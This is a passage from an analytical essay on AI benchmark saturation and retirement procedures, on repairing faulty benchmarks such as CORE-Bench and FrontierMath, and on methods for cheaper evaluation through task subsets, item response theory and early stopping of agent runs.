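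Using every item in the index wouldn't fix this. If five equally good models took a test and their scores differed only by independent chance errors, the gap between first and fifth would average about 1.6 standard errors. That gap gives an index of about 0.07, which counts as low saturation even though the models are equal. The square root overstates the noise, while the exponential formula gives a high value only when scores are unusually close. These two distortions partly cancel out, but not necessarily equally for large and small tests. Comparing models directly on the same items would avoid both.

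The index also leaves out half of Akhtar and colleagues' definition of saturation, which is that the top models score near the ceiling. LiveBench has the highest index in the table, but its top models score only about 79%, so the label "stagnant" may fit it better. The count of 29 therefore mixes saturated tests with stagnant ones.

The formula even shifts the index slightly in the wrong direction near the top of the scale, because standard errors are smaller there. If the two models in the worked example scored 99.0% and 96.1%, the gap would still be 2.9 points, but the index would fall from 0.94 to 0.67.

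The difference between saturation and stagnation matters for retirement because a stagnant test may start to separate models again. This may happen when a new kind of model appears, as Akhtar and Reuel say it did with the first version of ARC-AGI, or when someone corrects the answer key. An evaluator who retired every benchmark with a high index would discard some of these tests.

Finally, the study captures a single point in time, and its example leaderboards feature models from 2025. FrontierMath was one of the 60 benchmarks, and Epoch AI has since declared FrontierMath's hardest tier saturated.

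### A procedure for retiring a benchmark

San Joaquin and colleagues treat saturation as only one reason to deprecate a benchmark. They list seven criteria and expect others to emerge.

| Criterion | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Saturation | Scores are so close to the ceiling that further gains say little about ability. |
| Contamination | Models have memorised leaked items. |
| Statistical bias | The mix of items rewards a shortcut. A model can do well on a test for rare faults by reporting that nothing is wrong. |
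| High annotation error rate | Too many answers or labels are wrong. One review found errors in 57% of the virology questions it analysed in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. |
| Task obsolescence | The task no longer matters, such as unscrambling words as a test of reasoning. |
| Invalidated assumptions | The test simplifies its subject in a way that no longer fits. Finding one fact in a long text is a poor guide to jobs that need several facts combined. |
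| Semantic drift | The meaning of the task or its labels has changed since someone wrote the test. |

Evaluators can deprecate a benchmark fully or in part. Partial deprecation keeps the sound items and corrects or removes the rest. It suits contamination and statistical bias, because evaluators can remove the leaked items or rebalance the sample. Evaluators usually need to deprecate the whole benchmark if its task is obsolete or it rests on a false assumption, because correcting individual items won't make the test relevant. For annotation errors, the choice depends on how many there are and how much they affect the scores.

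The procedure has three phases. In the assessment phase, the people responsible for the benchmark regularly check it against the criteria, follow its scores and published criticism, and consult its users. In the reporting phase, they publish the reasons, the affected version, a timetable, any alternative test and advice on how to read old results. In the report, they should also allow researchers to keep using the old test for purposes such as archiving. In the notification phase, they announce the decision where they first published the benchmark and mark the benchmark clearly as retired in catalogues, much as journals mark retracted papers.

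One of San Joaquin and colleagues' invented examples shows how an appeal would work. A university group maintains a test of whether models can help people make controlled chemicals. A government safety institute finds flaws in the test and, considering the matter urgent, deprecates it before telling the group. The group appeals and offers to correct the flaws. The institute replies by a set deadline and asks for more data sources and newer compounds. When the group publishes an improved version, the institute updates its report to direct users to the new test.

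San Joaquin and colleagues want every official deprecation process to offer an appeal, with a named contact, a timetable and the option of partial deprecation. They also want a board of independent experts to review decisions. These protections matter because an official body can be wrong about a test or have its own reasons for disliking the results.

San Joaquin and colleagues propose the EU AI Office as a body that could run the procedure. The Office would review benchmarks for safety-critical abilities, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and publish a list of the benchmarks it had deprecated. They find a legal basis in the EU AI Act, reading Article 15(2) as putting the Office in charge of evaluating high-risk models and Article 51(3) as letting it supplement the benchmarks for deciding which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk. The Office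 could accredit outside organisations to handle specialised subjects and less urgent risks.

After a deprecation, the Office would notify national authorities, and companies that sell the affected models in the EU would have to update their published test results by a deadline. San Joaquin and colleagues also suggest that regulators could block access to models that companies had tested on deprecated benchmarks. That would give companies a strong reason to switch, but it could also penalise a company for running an old test alongside a new one to continue a long record of results, unless the rule covered only models that had not been adequately tested on a newer benchmark.

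San Joaquin and colleagues set no numerical thresholds in their framework, saying that these are beyond the scope of their paper. They compare their criteria to case law, in which past decisions guide later ones. This leaves room for judgement about tests with different uses, but two panels could follow the framework and reach opposite decisions from the same evidence.

A regulator could more safely use the saturation index to decide which benchmarks to examine first than to set a fixed cutoff, such as reviewing every benchmark above 0.7. To apply a cutoff, it would first have to decide how to count items, and in the worked example that choice moves a benchmark from 0.94 to 0.28. Akhtar and colleagues also warn that their categories summarise a continuous score and are not strict thresholds.

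Akhtar and Reuel warn that lists of approved benchmarks in regulation often can't keep up as tests become outdated, and an official list of deprecated benchmarks would have the same problem. One of San Joaquin and colleagues' sample reports allows six months between announcing a deprecation and putting it into effect. That is more than 40% of the fourteen months ARC-AGI-2 took to go from nearly unsolved to nearly solved.

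### Who declares a benchmark retired

San Joaquin and colleagues would let either a benchmark's creators or an outside body decide whether to retire it. The creators know the test best, but they may have run out of money or moved on to other work. Users and researchers are often better placed to see that a test's assumptions no longer hold. Government agencies, industry groups and public-interest organisations could therefore keep lists, each for a particular use.

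Private organisations already do parts of this work. The *Saturated & Legacy Benchmarks* page on CodeSOTA, an independent site that tracks AI scores, lists tests that the site considers worn out or abandoned. It describes GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tasks, as "effectively retired" since late 2022. The best combined scores had levelled off at about 91%, just above the human figure of 89.8%, and developers had already stopped submitting their leading models, so nobody needed to announce that the tests were retired.

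Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still describes the method and shows results. In a general account of its benchmarking, Epoch AI explains that it added a harder mathematics test as an older one approached saturation, but it gives no rule for when to withdraw a test.

AI companies also sometimes abandon prominent tests. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* called that benchmark unsuitable for measuring progress at the frontier. In February 2026 the company recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a test from Scale AI, but it withdrew the recommendation in July. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI had found faults in almost 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks.

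OpenAI supported its claim that SWE-Bench Pro was faulty with an audit. According to its *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*, software agents inspected suspect tasks several times, a researcher reviewed their findings, and five engineers examined each task in the flagged group. But OpenAI ran the audit itself, and it sells models that compete on these tests. Under San Joaquin and colleagues' procedure for official lists, Scale AI could have appealed to independent experts and offered a corrected version.

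Both groups of researchers want benchmark creators to plan for retirement when they design a test. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that creators state in advance whether they will revise, expand or retire a benchmark once the top models become statistically indistinguishable. In June 2026, Akhtar and Reuel still described a live index of saturation across benchmarks as a "future vision". The index would depend on public leaderboards, many of which are out of date or leave out new models.

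## The case for repairing a benchmark and measuring more with it

The saturation index uses only accuracy from each model. But two agents that solve the same share of tasks can differ in what they cost, how consistently they perform and how much time they save their users. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators lose this information if they retire a test as soon as accuracy stops separating the top models. They add that that point is a good time to correct the test, because strong agents run into faults that weak ones never reach.

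Their evidence comes from CORE-Bench, in which an agent gets the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the paper's results. The Hard version covers 45 papers in computer science, medicine and social science. The agent must install the software, run the code and answer questions about the output with little guidance beyond the README. Several members of Nadgir's team built CORE-Bench, so they have an interest in keeping it in use. They had also declared it solved six months earlier.

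### One model, three scores

In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench Hard with CORE-Agent, a scaffold the benchmark's team wrote to test every model with the same software. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the model with Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, and it scored 78%. The score rose to 95% after the team corrected the grading. The team announced the result in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

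The model was the same throughout. About two-thirds of the rise came from changing the scaffold and one-third from changing the grading. The better scaffold, Claude Code, was also cheaper, at $87 for the full set of tasks against $153 and $169 for two runs that scored 42%, according to the leaderboard page *CORE-Bench Hard*. But the older Opus 4.1 did worse with Claude Code, scoring 42% against 51% with CORE-Agent.

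The grading faults were mostly small. To build the benchmark, the team ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a range calculated from the three results. If all three were identical, the range had no width, and a tiny rounding difference counted as an error. Some questions were also ambiguous, so an answer based on a reasonable reading could be marked wrong. The team accepted the agent's answers on eight affected tasks and removed another task because its dataset was no longer online. When the benchmark was new, the best agents scored about 20%, and few got far enough to encounter these problems.

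### Why faulty items matter most near the ceiling

Before the corrections, Opus 4.5 with Claude Code had failed 10 of the 45 tasks. Only two of those failures were the agent's fault.

Faulty items typically lower high scores. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's items are unanswerable, perhaps because the official answer is wrong. A perfect model then scores 95%. If the faulty items are spread evenly, a model that can solve a share *a* of the sound items scores 0.95 × *a*.

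| Share of sound items solved | Recorded score | Share of recorded failures caused by faulty items |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 38.0% | 8% |
| 80% | 76.0% | 21% |
| 98% | 93.1% | 72% |
| 100% | 95.0% | 100% |

The weakest model loses two points, which hardly matters. But for the model that solves 98% of the sound items, most of the recorded failures are caused by errors in the benchmark.

Faulty items also make differences between good models look smaller. Suppose 5% of a test's items have wrong official answers, and one model fails 1% of the sound items while another fails 5%. Their recorded failure rates would be about 6.0% and 9.8%, so a fivefold difference would look less than twofold. A score well above 95% on this test would be suspicious, since a model can match a wrong official answer only by luck, by making the same mistake or by having seen the answer.

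### What a fuller check found

The first round of corrections fixed faults that had made the agent look worse than it was. Nadgir and colleagues also looked for faults that made agents look better than they were. They used a language model to search the logs, which record everything an agent does during a task. They then read the logs of every failed task and every task the language model had flagged.

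Of the benchmark's 45 tasks, 15 had errors and 20 had shortcuts. Four had both, so 31 had at least one fault. In one task, the agent had to report the label of the blue line in a graph, which it could guess from the plotting software's default colour order without reproducing the paper's results. Shortcuts like this raise scores, while grading errors usually lower them. An evaluator who checks only the failures will therefore tend to fix grading errors but miss shortcuts, which pushes scores up.

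Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added 10 new ones to make CORE-Bench v1.1, which has 39 tasks. They tested 20 combinations of model, scaffold and settings on it. The best combination solved every task, and several others missed only one. The corrected scores are more believable, but v1.1 is no better than the old version for ranking the top agents.

On v1.1, Opus 4.5 scored 82% with CORE-Agent and 90% with Claude Code, so the gap between the two scaffolds was 8 points, down from 36 in the 2025 runs. The tasks, the grading and some settings all changed between the two sets of runs, and it isn't clear which change mattered most. The gap was still large for GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort, which scored 51% with CORE-Agent and 95% with OpenAI's Codex CLI.

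High scores can also come from tuning an agent to one benchmark. To check for this, Nadgir and colleagues built CORE-Bench OOD ("out of distribution"), a set of 19 similar tasks drawn mostly from fields that the original didn't cover, such as physics, engineering and economics. Twelve agents scored between 84% and 100%, so the skill seems to carry over. With only 19 tasks, however, the test could easily miss a modest drop, because even a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate of about 83%.

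### Cost, reliability and scaffolds

Measuring cost revealed differences between agents with the same accuracy. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 (at high reasoning effort) both scored 97.4% on v1.1, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less. Comparing tokens instead of dollars would have given different results, because prices differ between companies and some scaffolds save money by reusing text the model has already processed.

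To measure reliability, Nadgir and colleagues ran five agents five more times each and asked the agents how confident they were in their answers. The agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of only 32%. Their confidence fell when commands failed, although failed commands were unrelated to the final result. No agent's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than chance. Users therefore can't rely on these agents' stated confidence to decide which results to check, a problem that an accuracy score would not have shown.

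Nadgir and colleagues also found that more accurate agents were more consistent from run to run. This is partly a mathematical consequence of their higher accuracy. If every task were equally hard, an agent with a 97% success rate would get the same verdict in two runs 94% of the time, compared with about 75% for an agent with an 85% success rate.

Opus 4.5 scored 82% with each of two scaffolds, CORE-Agent and the open-source OpenCode, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Some of those differences may be luck, since each combination had only one run. But Opus 4.5 solved every task with at least one of the scaffolds, which is good evidence that no unsolvable tasks remain in v1.1.

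The logs also suggest that some scaffolds do better because their agents more often fix a paper's code instead of rewriting it. Agents succeeded 95% of the time when they found the cause of a problem in the code and fixed it directly, compared with 68% when they abandoned the code and wrote their own version. The difference was about the same on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both approaches, so a tendency to rewrite code on harder papers doesn't fully explain it. Codex CLI used direct fixes 82% of the time and CORE-Agent 49%, which gives scaffold developers something specific to work on.

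A saturated test can also show when an agent gets worse. GPT-5.1's accuracy on v1.1 was about 40% higher with version 0.122 of Codex CLI than with version 0.130.0. With the newer version, the agent ran about two-thirds as many commands and wrote a quarter as much text.

### An experiment with people

Even a perfect score doesn't show that an agent saves anyone time. Nadgir and colleagues tested this in a small uplift study with 20 papers, half in machine learning and half in social science. Five of the researchers, all with master's degrees in data science, each tried to reproduce one result from each of ten papers, five with an agent (GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI) and five by hand, with web search but no generative AI. The study assigned papers and methods at random, while ensuring that each paper got at least one attempt with the agent and one without. Each of the 50 sessions was limited to three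 hours.

Some papers are harder to reproduce than others, and some people work faster. The analysis therefore modelled the logarithm of each session's length as the sum of a paper effect, a person effect and the effect of working by hand. The effect of working by hand was 0.7485, which means it took about 2.1 times as long (*e*^0.7485 ≈ 2.11). The published standard error implies a 95% interval from roughly 1.6 to 2.8.

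The three-hour time limit probably makes this an underestimate. Five of the 25 manual sessions reached the limit, and none of the sessions with an agent did. If one of those five would have taken six hours, the analysis counted it as three.

The result has other limits that may matter more. The participants were co-authors of the study and knew when they had an agent, which could have affected how they worked. Nadgir and colleagues had no verified answers for the papers, so they measured speed but not correctness. They also chose papers whose code was available and would take less than 45 minutes to run. In 19 of the 25 sessions with an agent, the agent did all the work after a person started it, so the study is better evidence about automation than about collaboration.

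The experiment supports measuring more than accuracy, but none of its 20 papers came from CORE-Bench, so an evaluator could retire CORE-Bench and still run the experiment.

### The correction of FrontierMath

CORE-Bench is small enough that its team could read the logs one by one. FrontierMath was harder to repair because few people can check its problems. Early human reviews had suggested that about one problem in 20 needed correction, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed that most of the flags were valid and promised a full human review.

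The final count, in June, was higher, at 147 of 350 problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12. The fault rate was 43% in the easier tiers and 38% in Tier 4. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the faults as "small but critical errors" without sorting them by type. It reports that scores rose for all models while their ranking stayed similar. One would expect this if the faults had mostly caused correct answers to be marked wrong and had affected all models about equally.

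The correction changes what older results mean. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reported that the best model had scored 29% in a single run and that all models together had solved 57% of the problems at least once. About 58% of the problems later turned out to need no correction. The closeness of the last two figures could be a coincidence, because models may still have solved some problems with small errors. But some of the problems that seemed out of reach in 2025 were probably impossible for any solver because of their errors.

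The correction's effect on a particular model's score is harder to determine. Digital Applied compares GPT-5.5's scores from two reports, about 35% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one, and attributes most of the rise to the correction. The correction alone could barely produce a rise that large. On the private problems, 35% is 17 out of 48. Even if GPT-5.5 had failed all the faulty problems before and then solved all 12 corrected ones, it would have reached only 29 out of 41, or 71%. Luck or different test settings probably contributed too.

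### Objections to repair

Repairing a benchmark takes expert time and may have to be done more than once. Nadgir and colleagues acknowledge that searching logs won't find every fault, and they expect to keep updating both sets of tasks. But a new test needs checking too. Nadgir and colleagues removed 12 of the 30 tasks first written for CORE-Bench OOD and edited 8 in the first round, then removed 5 more from the revised set after further runs. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* warns that the benchmark may also contain errors, because AI translated 18 of its 68 problems into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Repair can also be quick, as when Epoch AI released the corrected FrontierMath about a month after its notice.

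Correcting a benchmark also means that new scores can't be compared directly with old ones, as the CORE-Bench team conceded when it declared the benchmark solved. If only the official answer was wrong, evaluators can restore the comparison by regrading saved answers at almost no cost. If the question changed, they have to rerun the old models or link the two sets of scores statistically. Keeping the faulty version would preserve the comparison, but once models score near the ceiling, differences between their scores would largely reflect the benchmark's errors.

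The objection about contamination is the hardest to answer. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned the 300 original problems, owns them and can see their solutions, except the solutions to a planned set of 50. Correcting an answer doesn't undo that access. CORE-Bench has a similar weakness because its papers are public and the agents can search the web. In one failed run, an agent looked up a paper's published results instead of reproducing them, and submitted the wrong figure. The best protection is to hold some items back from the start. The CORE-Bench team kept a second set of papers secret, to use once an agent passed 80%. Without such a reserve, partial deprecation is possible only if enough items haven't leaked.

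### When repair only delays retirement

An evaluator can often tell whether a repair is worthwhile by checking the best model's failures first. If the best model scores 60% and half of its failures are faults in the test, it is still failing many sound items, so a corrected version could distinguish it from other models for some time. If it scores 78% and eight of its ten failures are faults, as happened with CORE-Bench, the corrected test will be close to saturated when it is released. The evaluator should also check a sample of the successes, since shortcuts may be hiding real weaknesses.

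Repairing a nearly saturated test can still help show whether models have mastered the task or have only reached a limit set by errors in the answer key. The repair of FrontierMath's Tier 4 extended the test's useful life by only about three months, but without the repair, the leading models would have seemed stuck well below 100%, and people might have mistaken that for a limit on their mathematical ability.

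Repairing a benchmark only delays its retirement if people keep using the corrected accuracy score to rank the leading models. No correction will make CORE-Bench v1.1 hard enough to rank them. A developer choosing between scaffolds has more reason to keep it, because GPT-5.4's score ranges from 51% to 97% depending on the scaffold and settings.

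## The case for running fewer tasks

A benchmark can be worth keeping but too expensive to run in full every time a developer changes an agent's prompt or scaffold. Much of the spending yields little information, because almost all comparable models get the same result on many of the items. Evaluators can instead run a subset of the items, or stop some runs early, and estimate the remaining results. This works well for finding out which of several similar agents is best, but less well for getting an exact score or for testing a model much stronger than those used to choose the subset.

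### Why most items add little

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, treats the chance of solving an item as a function of the item's difficulty and the test-taker's ability. The simplest version is the one-parameter model, also called the Rasch model. It places ability, *θ*, and difficulty, *β*, on the same scale and gives the chance of a correct answer as

*p* = 1 / ( 1 + *e*^(*β* − *θ*) )

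A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance is 73% if its ability is one unit higher and 95% if it is three units higher.

Evaluators learn the most about a model's ability from items whose results are hard to predict. In the one-parameter item response model, an item's information is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the AI model being tested solves it. This is highest, at 0.25, when half of comparable models solve the item. An item that 98% of them solve has 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196, or about 8% as much, so evaluators would have to run 13 such items to learn as much as they would from one that half solve. The same is true of items that only 2% solve.

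Each item adds information about a model's ability, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information. A hundred items that 98% of models solve give a standard error of 0.71 units, the same as eight items that half of models solve.

The one-parameter model assumes that every item is equally good at telling strong models from weak ones, which isn't true of a faulty item. If a grading program accepts half of all answers at random, about half of the models will pass, and the item will look as informative as possible although it carries no information. A two-parameter model corrects for this by giving each item a discrimination, *α*, which is near zero for the randomly graded item. Each item's information becomes *α*²*p*(1 − *p*). But estimating *α* requires results from many models, which agent benchmarks seldom have.

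### Ways to choose a subset

The simplest method is to run a random sample of items and report the share solved. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested this on 19 benchmarks. The estimates differed from the full score by an average of 4.8 percentage points with 50 items, 3.3 with 100 and 2.1 with 200.

Evaluators can also run only representative items. Anchor Points, a 2024 method, groups items that earlier models tended to solve or fail together, runs one item from each group and weights its result by the group's size. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) combines this approach with item response theory to replace about 14,000 MMLU questions with 100 selected ones, and reports an average error under 2%. For a model that scores 65%, a random sample of 100 questions would be off by about 3.8 points on average.

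Another method, metabench, picks items from several benchmarks at once. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) describes it as dividing the range of model abilities into bands and keeping the most informative item for each band. The method needs results from many models to work well.

An adaptive test chooses each item based on the model's results so far. The software starts with an average ability estimate and picks the item that gives the most information at that level. It then updates the estimate after each answer, choosing a harder item if the model solved the last one and an easier item if it failed. The test stops after a set number of items.

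The share of informative items a model solves can be far from its score on the full benchmark, so evaluators have to convert it. Suppose a model runs 100 of a benchmark's 500 items and solves 55. The evaluator estimates the model's ability from those results, uses it to calculate the model's chance of solving each of the other 400 items, and adds up those chances to get an expected 280 solved. The estimated full score is (55 + 280) / 500, or 67%, compared with 55% on the items the model ran.

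All of these methods except plain random sampling need item-by-item results from earlier models. Most also need those models to have answered the same items, though *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) proposes a method without this requirement.

### Keeping the ranking and losing the score

When a benchmark is cut to fewer tasks, the ranking of agents is easier to preserve than their scores. Suppose a benchmark has 40 easy tasks that every agent solves, 20 hard tasks that none solves and 40 tasks in between. Agent A solves 30 of the middle tasks and agent B solves 20, so their full scores are 70% and 60%. On the middle tasks alone, they score 75% and 50%. Neither score matches the full benchmark, and the gap grows from 10 points to 25, but A still ranks ahead of B.

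Ndzomga used this idea to build a method for evaluating agents. The evaluator keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. A task at either end of that range still carries 84% of the maximum information. Ndzomga tried the rule on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and on seven benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The rule cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% on seven of the eight benchmarks. The exception was SciCode, where only four of the 65 tasks fell within the range.

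To test whether the smaller benchmarks would work for new agents, Ndzomga left some agents out when selecting tasks, then compared the results with the full benchmark. The table shows the best selection method's result on each benchmark, averaged across benchmarks. *R*² is the share of the variation in full scores that the prediction explains, and 1 is perfect.

| Agents left out | Rank correlation | *R*² for scores |
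|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Each new agent, in order of submission | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| All agents that use one scaffold | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| A random fifth of the agents | 0.90 | 0.54 |

The ranking held up in all four tests, but the score predictions got much worse. These figures are a little better than a user could expect, because they come from whichever method turned out best on each benchmark. The 30–70% rule alone did nearly as well at ranking, with correlations from 0.90 to 0.99 on the seven benchmarks where it could be used.

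Rank correlations of this size are less impressive than they look, because the subset is part of the full benchmark. If every agent were equally good and the results differed only by luck, scores on a random half of the tasks would still correlate at about 0.71 with the full score. Results on tasks of medium difficulty vary more from agent to agent than results on easy or hard ones, so a half made up of those tasks would correlate even more strongly. A fairer test would compare the subset with a separate run of the full benchmark.

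Ndzomga also argues that rankings are more trustworthy than scores, even on the full benchmark. Benchmark tasks are not a representative sample of real work, and some graders give credit for incomplete solutions, so absolute scores are biased. If the bias shifts or stretches all scores in the same way, the ranking stays the same. But some faults favour particular agents, such as a shortcut that only some of them find, and dropping tasks doesn't remove that advantage.

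Whether a small subset of tasks is enough also depends on what the evaluator is ranking. Hardy and colleagues estimate that the benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard rank complete agents, each a fixed pairing of model and scaffold, with a reliability between 0.935 and 0.994. The range for the underlying models is only 0.148 to 0.841, because a different scaffold can change which model ranks higher. A buyer choosing between finished agents can therefore run fewer tasks, but a researcher comparing models should use some of the savings to test more scaffolds.

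Spreading tasks across benchmarks also makes rankings more reliable. Hardy and colleagues project that a fixed number of tasks would rank models on varied agent work with a reliability of about 0.44 if they all came from one benchmark and 0.75 if they came from nine. Some models do unusually well on one benchmark, and these advantages average out over several. Hardy and colleagues project from their statistical model that the saving could be up to 83% of the cost.

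### One agent over 52 days

Most of this research compares different models, but a company is more likely to retest one agent as it changes. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studies such a case at Meta. The agent answers questions about data for tens of thousands of people a month, and one run of its 519-question benchmark takes about three hours. The study used 287 past runs from the first 28 days to set up each method and 287 from the next 24 days to test it.

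The table shows the average difference between the estimated score and the score from the full run, in percentage points.

| How the questions were chosen | 100 questions | 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive test, several kinds of ability | 1.97 | 1.03 |
| Adaptive test, one kind of ability | 2.92 | 1.37 |
| Fixed set, spread evenly over difficulty | 2.65 | 1.40 |
| Fixed set, groups with similar past results | 2.46 | 2.12 |
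| Fixed set, groups with similar item parameters | 2.88 | 2.07 |
| Random sample | 2.94 | 1.79 |

The best adaptive test used a two-parameter model with several abilities per agent, because an agent can be good at one kind of question and poor at another. With 100 questions, it was about as accurate as a random sample of 180.

She and Lin nevertheless adopted the evenly spread fixed set. In an adaptive test, each question depends on the answers before it, but their evaluation system runs questions in parallel. A fixed set also lets developers compare two versions of the agent question by question and see what changed. With 200 questions, the set had a rank correlation of 0.972 with the full benchmark and put about 93% of pairs of runs in the right order.

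The fixed set also worked for other agents. She and Lin applied it without changes to 299 runs from five other families of agents with different tools and scaffolds. With 200 questions, the average error was 1.47 points, compared with 1.86 for a random sample. For the original agent, a set based on 14 runs from a single day did about as well as one based on all four weeks, perhaps because the agent was mature and changed little during the study. The set might need more frequent updates for an agent in early development.

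She and Lin also tried reusing old results. If nearly all recent runs had the same result on a question, they recorded that result instead of running the question again. Under their loosest rule, they ran about 20% of the benchmark. The estimated scores were off by 7.4 points on average, but the rank correlation was 0.90. The rule records a pass for a question that 75% of recent runs solved. This rounding probably moves all the scores in much the same direction, so their order barely changes. The drawback for a developer looking for new faults is that reusing an old result hides the failure when an update breaks something that always used to work.

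### Stopping a run early

Evaluators can also save money by stopping a run early. *EarlyEval* (Shi et al.) describes an agent that took 45 steps to fix a software fault. It made the successful change at step 23 and spent the rest of the run testing it. An observer who knew the right answer could have stopped the run at that step and recorded a success.

EarlyEval does this with two classifiers, one for success and one for failure. Shi and colleagues trained them on other agents' complete runs, using features such as repeated actions, error messages, the text of the agent's commands and, where available, overlap with the official solution. After each step, the classifiers estimate the agent's chances of success and failure. If either estimate crosses a threshold, the software ends the run and records the predicted result.

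Shi and colleagues tested the system on more than 21,000 runs, each time holding out the agent under test. On SWE-bench Verified, with a threshold of 95%, it stopped 35% of the runs and correctly predicted the outcome of 95% of those. This removed 26% of the steps and 33% of the text the models read. About 1.7% of all runs ended with a wrong result, and an agent's score moved by 1.1 points on average. The rank correlation with the full results was 0.991. A threshold of 75% removed 63% of the steps, but scores moved by 4.1 points.

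On Terminal-Bench, the classifiers worked less well with new scaffolds than with new models. At the recommended settings, they saved 25% of steps when the model was absent from the training data, and 18% when the scaffold was absent. The classifiers depend on patterns in a run, such as when the agent edits, tests and reads feedback, and the scaffold influences these patterns.

Shi and colleagues chose the threshold for each benchmark after seeing how far the scores moved, picking the lowest one that kept the average shift within about two points. The small shifts are therefore partly a result of that choice, and a user with a new benchmark might see larger shifts.

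The system can also underrate the best agents. Outside SWE-bench Verified, predictions of failure were much more reliable than predictions of success, so Shi and colleagues used only the failure classifier for their rankings on the other two benchmarks. A wrong prediction of failure can only lower a score. On Toolathlon, a test of tool use, agents lost 0.9 points on average, but the top three lost 1.9, 2.2 and 1.2. Strong agents may recover more often from runs that look hopeless, which would explain their larger losses. The effect is small in a ranking of 22 agents, but it could matter when the leaders are close.

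Evaluators can stop runs early and also use a smaller set of tasks, because one method shortens runs and the other reduces their number. The errors may not stay as small when they combine the methods, because the informative tasks are those on which success is hard to predict from past results, and their outcomes may also be harder to predict partway through a run.

### Careful selection and random samples

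Researchers disagree about how much the choice of items matters. Zhang and colleagues compared 11 methods, and the strongest challenge to careful selection came from a random sample followed by a regression. The regression is fitted to earlier models' results to predict the full score from the sampled items. With 50 items, this method had an average error of 2.9 points, against 3.3 for the best version of the tinyBenchmarks method. Picking the best of 10,000 random samples reduced the error only to 2.7. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the prediction step matters much more than the selection step.

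Their averages don't support their further conclusion that no method beats a plain random sample with twice as many items, even among similar models. The regression with 50 items had a smaller error than a plain random sample of 100, which had an error of 3.3 points. Results for 100 selected items and 200 random ones were almost equal.

Bowyer and colleagues accept the argument about prediction but find that selection still helps. Their method adds items one at a time, favouring those whose results track the full score without repeating what the chosen items already show. A regression that can account for pairs of items then predicts the score. They tested the method on two public leaderboards, one with results for 448 models. When it used 30 models to choose 5% of the questions, it had smaller errors and better rankings than the alternatives, including the search through 10,000 samples.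 The advantage disappeared when there were too few earlier models, and the search was about as good on tests with graded rather than right-or-wrong results.

The evidence from agents favours simple rules. Ndzomga compared the 30–70% rule with a method that repeatedly added whichever task most improved the prediction. On Online Mind2Web, the more elaborate method had an average rank correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.81 for random samples and 0.92 for the simple rule. With 300 tasks but only 22 agents, the elaborate method could easily pick tasks that predicted well only by chance. In She and Lin's study, grouping similar questions was less accurate than random sampling once the subset reached 200 questions, but spreading questions evenly over difficulty was still more accurate.

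A random sample of tasks does well on average, but some samples do much worse. On CORE-Bench Hard, random subsets had an average rank correlation of 0.78, and the worst had 0.59. On Terminal-Bench, where 101 agents had tried each task five times, random subsets averaged 0.98, the same as the 30–70% rule, and the worst had 0.96. Choosing a better subset therefore helps most on small, noisy benchmarks, where evaluators have the least data for finding one. Sorting the tasks by difficulty and sampling evenly or from the middle is a sensible compromise, because it requires only a difficulty score for each task.

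### Subsets chosen on weaker models

The more serious dispute is about new models that outperform all earlier ones. Companies most want quick results for these models, but Zhang and colleagues found that most methods fail on them. For each benchmark, they ranked the models by full score, set up each method using the weakest half, and then used 50 items to estimate the scores of the best 30%. The table compares the average errors for these top models with those for a random mix of models, in percentage points.

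| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random sample and regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 samples and regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Anchor Points | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| tinyBenchmarks, combined version | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Random sample with corrected predictions | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The methods that did best on similar models had some of the largest errors on stronger ones. A regression fitted to weak models has no high scores in its data, so its estimates tend to be too low, closer to the scores it was fitted to. Running more items barely helps the regression. With 200 items, its error was still 11.1 points, while the random sample's had fallen to 2.0. The tinyBenchmarks method lost its advantage on stronger models but was still about as accurate as a random sample.

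The corrected method, which Zhang and colleagues adapted from other areas of statistics, beat the random sample on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. It starts from the share of sampled items that the new model solved and adjusts for whether the sample was unusually hard or easy:

estimate = *s* + (1 − *n*/*N*) × ( *u* − *t* )

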